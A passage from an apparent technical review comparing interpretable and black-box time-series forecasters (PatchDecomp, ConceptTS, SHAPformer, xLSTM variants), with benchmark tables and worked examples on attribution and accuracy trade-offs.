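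The tie on the artificial data is also weaker evidence than it looks. The generator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which no model can forecast, so an RMSE of 0.059 is close to the minimum and no model could do much better. The 100,000 training examples were also enough to train every network well.

### PatchDecomp: a forecast as a sum over patches

PatchDecomp pays for its explanation in a more definite way, by restricting how parts of the input can combine. Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026), in *PatchDecomp*, cut every input series, exogenous ones included, into patches such as single days. A small network turns each patch $p$ into a vector $z_p$ without seeing the others. One attention layer then combines the vectors. With one head, and leaving out a scaling constant, the forecast for a future patch is

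$$
\hat y = \sum_p c_p, \qquad
c_p = W\bigl(a_p V z_p + w_p \odot z_p\bigr), \qquad
a_p = \frac{\exp(q^\top K z_p)}{\sum_r \exp(q^\top K z_r)} .
$$

$W$, $V$, $K$ and the $w_p$ are trained weights, and $q$ depends only on static information and on which future patch the model is forecasting. Since nothing nonlinear follows the attention layer, the contributions $c_p$ add up exactly to the forecast. A last step restores the target's original mean and scale. Summing $c_p$ over a variable's patches gives that variable's signed contribution, in the unit of the forecast.

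The contributions have a weakness similar to RETAIN's. The attention weights share one denominator, so a change in the wind patch alters the weight on the pollution patch. Suppose the pollution patch has a score of 1 and a value of 40 µg/m³, the wind patch has a score of 0 and a value of −10, and the $w_p$ are zero. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the contributions are 29.2 and −2.7. If stronger wind raises the wind patch's score to 1 and changes its value to −20, the weights become 0.5 each and the contributions 20 and −10. The change in wind alone has lowered the forecast by 16.6 µg/m³, but 9.2 of that appears as a smaller contribution from pollution.

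In the July benchmark, PatchDecomp's MSE is 4% higher than TQNet's. Comparing it with PatchTST is closer to a controlled test, because PatchTST also works on patches of one series at a time but passes them through a full Transformer, where they can combine freely. PatchTST's mean MSE is 0.356 against PatchDecomp's 0.358, and PatchDecomp is more accurate on three of the five datasets. By that measure, the exact sum raises MSE by less than 1%.

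Tomioka and Yoshimura's own results vary much more. With a window of 512 steps instead of 96, PatchDecomp had the lowest MSE of ten models on ETTh1. On ETTm1, at a horizon of 192 steps, its MSE was 0.569 and DLinear's was 0.333. In the July benchmark, PatchDecomp was slightly ahead of DLinear on ETTm1. A restriction built into the design would reduce accuracy in both tests, so the large gap on ETTm1 more likely comes from the longer window or from training.

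Their other test is closer to the Beijing task, because exogenous variables matter in it. The models forecast the next 24 hours of electricity prices in five markets from the previous week of prices, with forecasts of demand and of generation among the inputs. The cells give the MSE in squared price units:

| Market | PatchDecomp | TFT | Lowest among the four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | 18.32 | **16.72** | 17.86 |
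| PJM (US) | **28.81** | 32.42 | 30.88 |
| Belgium | **182.93** | 187.65 | 184.70 |
| France | 218.42 | **215.81** | 218.75 |
| Germany | 65.18 | **58.99** | 59.15 |

In every market, one of the two interpretable models had the lowest error, and in three it was the TFT. So the TFT's poor results in the other two benchmarks do not extend to tasks with informative exogenous variables and complete inputs. However, the comparison does not include TimeXer, a black-box Transformer that other researchers built specifically for exogenous variables.

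Tomioka and Yoshimura trained each model five times per market. PatchDecomp highlighted about the same patches each time, while the TFT's importances changed considerably in some markets.

### ConceptTS: paying to close a bypass

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of the accuracy lost to an interpretability restriction, partly because the restriction could be adjusted without changing anything else. The model forecasts PM2.5 at monitoring stations in Beijing, using a newer dataset than the embassy readings. It explains its forecasts through named conditions, or concepts, such as "is the sub-window cold?". A language model proposes the concepts once, before training, and writes a short program for each that labels the training data.

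For each concept, the network estimates a probability $p$ that the condition holds and passes on the mixture $p\,e^+ + (1-p)\,e^-$ of two trained vectors. These vectors are the same for every input, so the probabilities are the only route from the data to the forecast, apart from one bypass. The bypass is a narrow channel that carries continuous information directly to the last layers, and the training loss includes a penalty on its use. The table shows what happened as Jiang and colleagues raised the penalty. The last column is the error when the trained network had to do without the bypass:

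| Weight of the penalty | MAE of the full network, µg/m³ | MAE with concepts only, µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 ± 0.42 | 33.07 ± 5.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 ± 0.64 | 18.75 ± 3.90 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 ± 0.54 | 15.43 ± 0.59 |

Forcing the forecast through the concepts raised the MAE by 21%. At the weakest penalty, the network is almost as accurate as the best baseline (XGBoost, with 12.34), but a user learns little from its concepts about how it reached the forecast. An interpretable model with an unpenalised side channel can therefore appear to lose no accuracy in a benchmark because its explanation has little effect on the forecast. Jiang and colleagues found the same fault in ProtoTS. In their tests, its similarity scores became nearly uniform across inputs, and most of the information was in a separate multiplier that a user does not see as part of the explanation.

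Even with the bypass disabled, the concept probabilities contain more information than the concepts' names suggest. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the estimated probabilities with the correct yes-or-no labels, the MAE rose from 15.4 to 23.3. A probability of 0.9 for "cold" apparently also encodes how cold it was.

The 21% applies to networks that received the actual future values of the weather and of five other pollutants, including PM10, which covers all particles up to 10 micrometres and so includes PM2.5 itself. The task was closer to estimating one pollutant from others measured at the same hour than to forecasting. When the models had only past readings, ConceptTS had an MAE of 55.59 µg/m³, and the best black-box model's was only 0.81 lower, or 1.5%. Interpretability seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when even the best forecast is poor, because there is less accuracy to lose.

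### A black box with Shapley values

A service can also keep the most accurate model and compute Shapley values for its forecasts, at the price of computing time. Hertel and colleagues measured this time on the TransnetBW data:

| Method | Model runs per explanation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation Explainer, 2,184 separate inputs | 4,368,000 | 484 |
| The same method with the inputs in 13 groups | 26,000 | 3.5 |
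| SHAPformer, 13 groups | 8,192 | 0.6 |

The first method treats every hour of every variable as a separate input. It draws ten random orders, runs through each forwards and backwards, and replaces missing inputs with 100 samples at every step, which gives 2,184 × 10 × 2 × 100 runs. The second method does the same for 13 groups of inputs, one for each of the seven past days of load and each of the six exogenous variables. SHAPformer needs no samples and runs once for each of the $2^{13}$ possible subsets of these groups.

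Eight minutes might be acceptable for one forecast. Explaining a year of hourly forecasts, say to find out why the model fails on some days, would take 49 days with the first method, 8.6 hours with the second and 1.5 hours with SHAPformer. Most of the saving comes from grouping the inputs, which any user can do. With the eight Beijing variables as groups, taking 100 samples for each of the 256 subsets requires 25,600 runs, about as many as the 3.5-second method uses. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to build interpretability into a small forecaster, but a strong one for data like the NASDAQ set, where 82 variables make an exact calculation impossible because each further group doubles the number of subsets.

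SHAPformer avoids the unnatural input combinations that the grouped method still creates, but it would replace the model that the service would otherwise use. SHAPformer was almost as accurate as the plain Transformer but took about 13 times as long to train.

Economists also use this approach. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, estimates the persistent part of US inflation with neural networks that take in 122 economic indicators each month. The paper does not represent the bank's views, and the bank is not known to run the model. Shapley values divide every movement of the estimate among groups of indicators. They attribute 41% to 52% of the post-pandemic rise of roughly five percentage points to the labour market, and at most 0.7 points to prices, including energy prices. The forecasts were more accurate than those of the standard statistical model of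 trend inflation and about as accurate as an autoregression, a linear forecast from past inflation alone.

Like built-in weights, Shapley values can differ between networks trained on the same data. Montes-Galdón used two network designs to estimate a second trend, meant to predict inflation over the following year. Shapley values attributed the trend's early rise mainly to the recovery of activity and employment in one design, and to the 2020 surge in money and credit in the other.

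### Forecasting each series on its own

PatchTST forecasts each series from its own past, using the same weights for every series. This is called channel independence. In the July benchmark, PatchTST did as well as iTransformer (0.356 against 0.358), which uses attention to combine the series. The result suggests that a network can keep series apart while reading them, as partitioned memory does, and lose little accuracy. If so, any accuracy IMV-LSTM loses is more likely to come from how it combines the rows at the end.

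But the two designs keep different things apart. For Beijing, they would work as follows:

| | Separate-series forecaster | IMV-Tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of PM2.5 uses | past PM2.5 only | all eight variables |
| The wind memory serves to forecast | wind | PM2.5 |
| Weights of the recurrent layer | one set, shared by all series | one set per variable |
| Parameters, ten units per series | 480 | 3,840 |
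| Training examples per set of weights | eight per window | one per window |

The separate-series forecaster has an eighth of the parameters and eight times the examples, which could explain much of its success on small datasets. IMV-Tensor does not have this advantage. However, the separate-series forecaster can't show a user how wind affects pollution, because wind contributes exactly zero to its pollution forecast.

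This makes it a useful baseline for an interpretable network. If a forecaster that reads only past pollution is as accurate as one that reads all eight variables, the second network gains no accuracy from the weather. A weight of 0.3 for wind would then be one of many that give equally good forecasts. The price data above and the traffic data, which cover 862 roads, suggest that other series do help in some tasks.

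A third option is to train a separate model for each target. Unlike a channel-independent model, each of these still reads every series as input. Park, Kang and Kang (2026), in *Not All Variables Agree*, trained iTransformer on all the series of seven datasets together and then trained one model per series. The separate models were more accurate for 35 of the 64 series, but some of the gaps are probably noise, since retraining with another seed changed the error by about 1%. Still, IMV-LSTM and DeLELSTM are already trained for a single target, so benchmark errors averaged over jointly trained series may understate how accurate a black-box model would be if it also had to forecast only PM2.5.

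### Recurrent forecasters after the LSTM

Recurrent networks are not out of date as forecasters. The xLSTM revises the LSTM with exponential gates, which can exceed 1, and new forms of memory cell. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StoxLSTM*, a different group from the one behind DeLELSTM, added random variables to its hidden state so that the network can represent uncertainty. They compared StoxLSTM with three earlier forecasters based on the xLSTM and with several other models. These are the MSEs at a horizon of 192 steps:

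| Model | Type | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoxLSTM | xLSTM | 0.370 | 0.261 | 0.136 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | xLSTM | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.186 |
| xLSTMTime | xLSTM | 0.401 | 0.329 | 0.192 |
| P-sLSTM | xLSTM | 0.420 | 0.329 | 0.197 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.413 | 0.333 | 0.194 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.441 | 0.377 | 0.221 |
| DLinear | linear | 0.405 | 0.335 | 0.220 |

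The three older xLSTM networks are about as accurate as PatchTST. StoxLSTM's lead on Weather is much larger than the differences among the other models, and it should be independently replicated before anyone relies on it. These errors can't be compared with those in the July benchmark, because most of the models here read a longer window. For example, PatchTST's MSE on Weather at this horizon is 0.194 here and 0.225 in the July benchmark. Window length changed the error by more than the gap between most interpretable and black-box models.

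StoxLSTM also forecasts each series on its own and cuts it into patches. When Wang and colleagues removed both features and shortened the window from 336 to 96 steps, the average MSE on household and business electricity use rose from 0.139 to 0.533. Because they made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from mixing the series. On solar power, the version that mixed the series was slightly better at the two shorter horizons and worse at the longer ones.

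StoxLSTM and P-sLSTM treat each series separately, so they cannot show what one variable contributes to the forecast of another. Wang and colleagues compare only forecast errors for xLSTM-Mixer and xLSTMTime, so their comparison does not establish whether either model can show these contributions.

One of the two xLSTM cells does have a property that a builder of interpretable networks could use. With $z_t$ for the candidate, and $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ for the gates, each unit computes

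$$
c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t} .
$$

The second quantity, $n_t$, adds up the gates in the same way that $c_t$ adds up the gated candidates. If both start at zero, their ratio is a weighted average of all past candidates:

$$
\frac{c_t}{n_t} = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \omega_s z_s, \qquad \omega_s = \frac{i_s\, f_{s+1} \cdots f_t}{n_t}, \qquad \sum_s \omega_s = 1 .
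$$

For example, input gates of 1, 2 and 4 over three hours, with forget gates of 0.5 in the second and third, give weights of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. The cell therefore computes weights over time without an attention layer. However, each unit has its own weights, and in an ordinary layer every unit mixes all the variables. If each variable had its own block of units and the forecast were a weighted sum of their outputs, the forecast would split into signed contributions by variable and, within each variable, by hour. The split by hour would be less clean, because the candidate for one hour can also depend on earlier hours through the previous hidden state.
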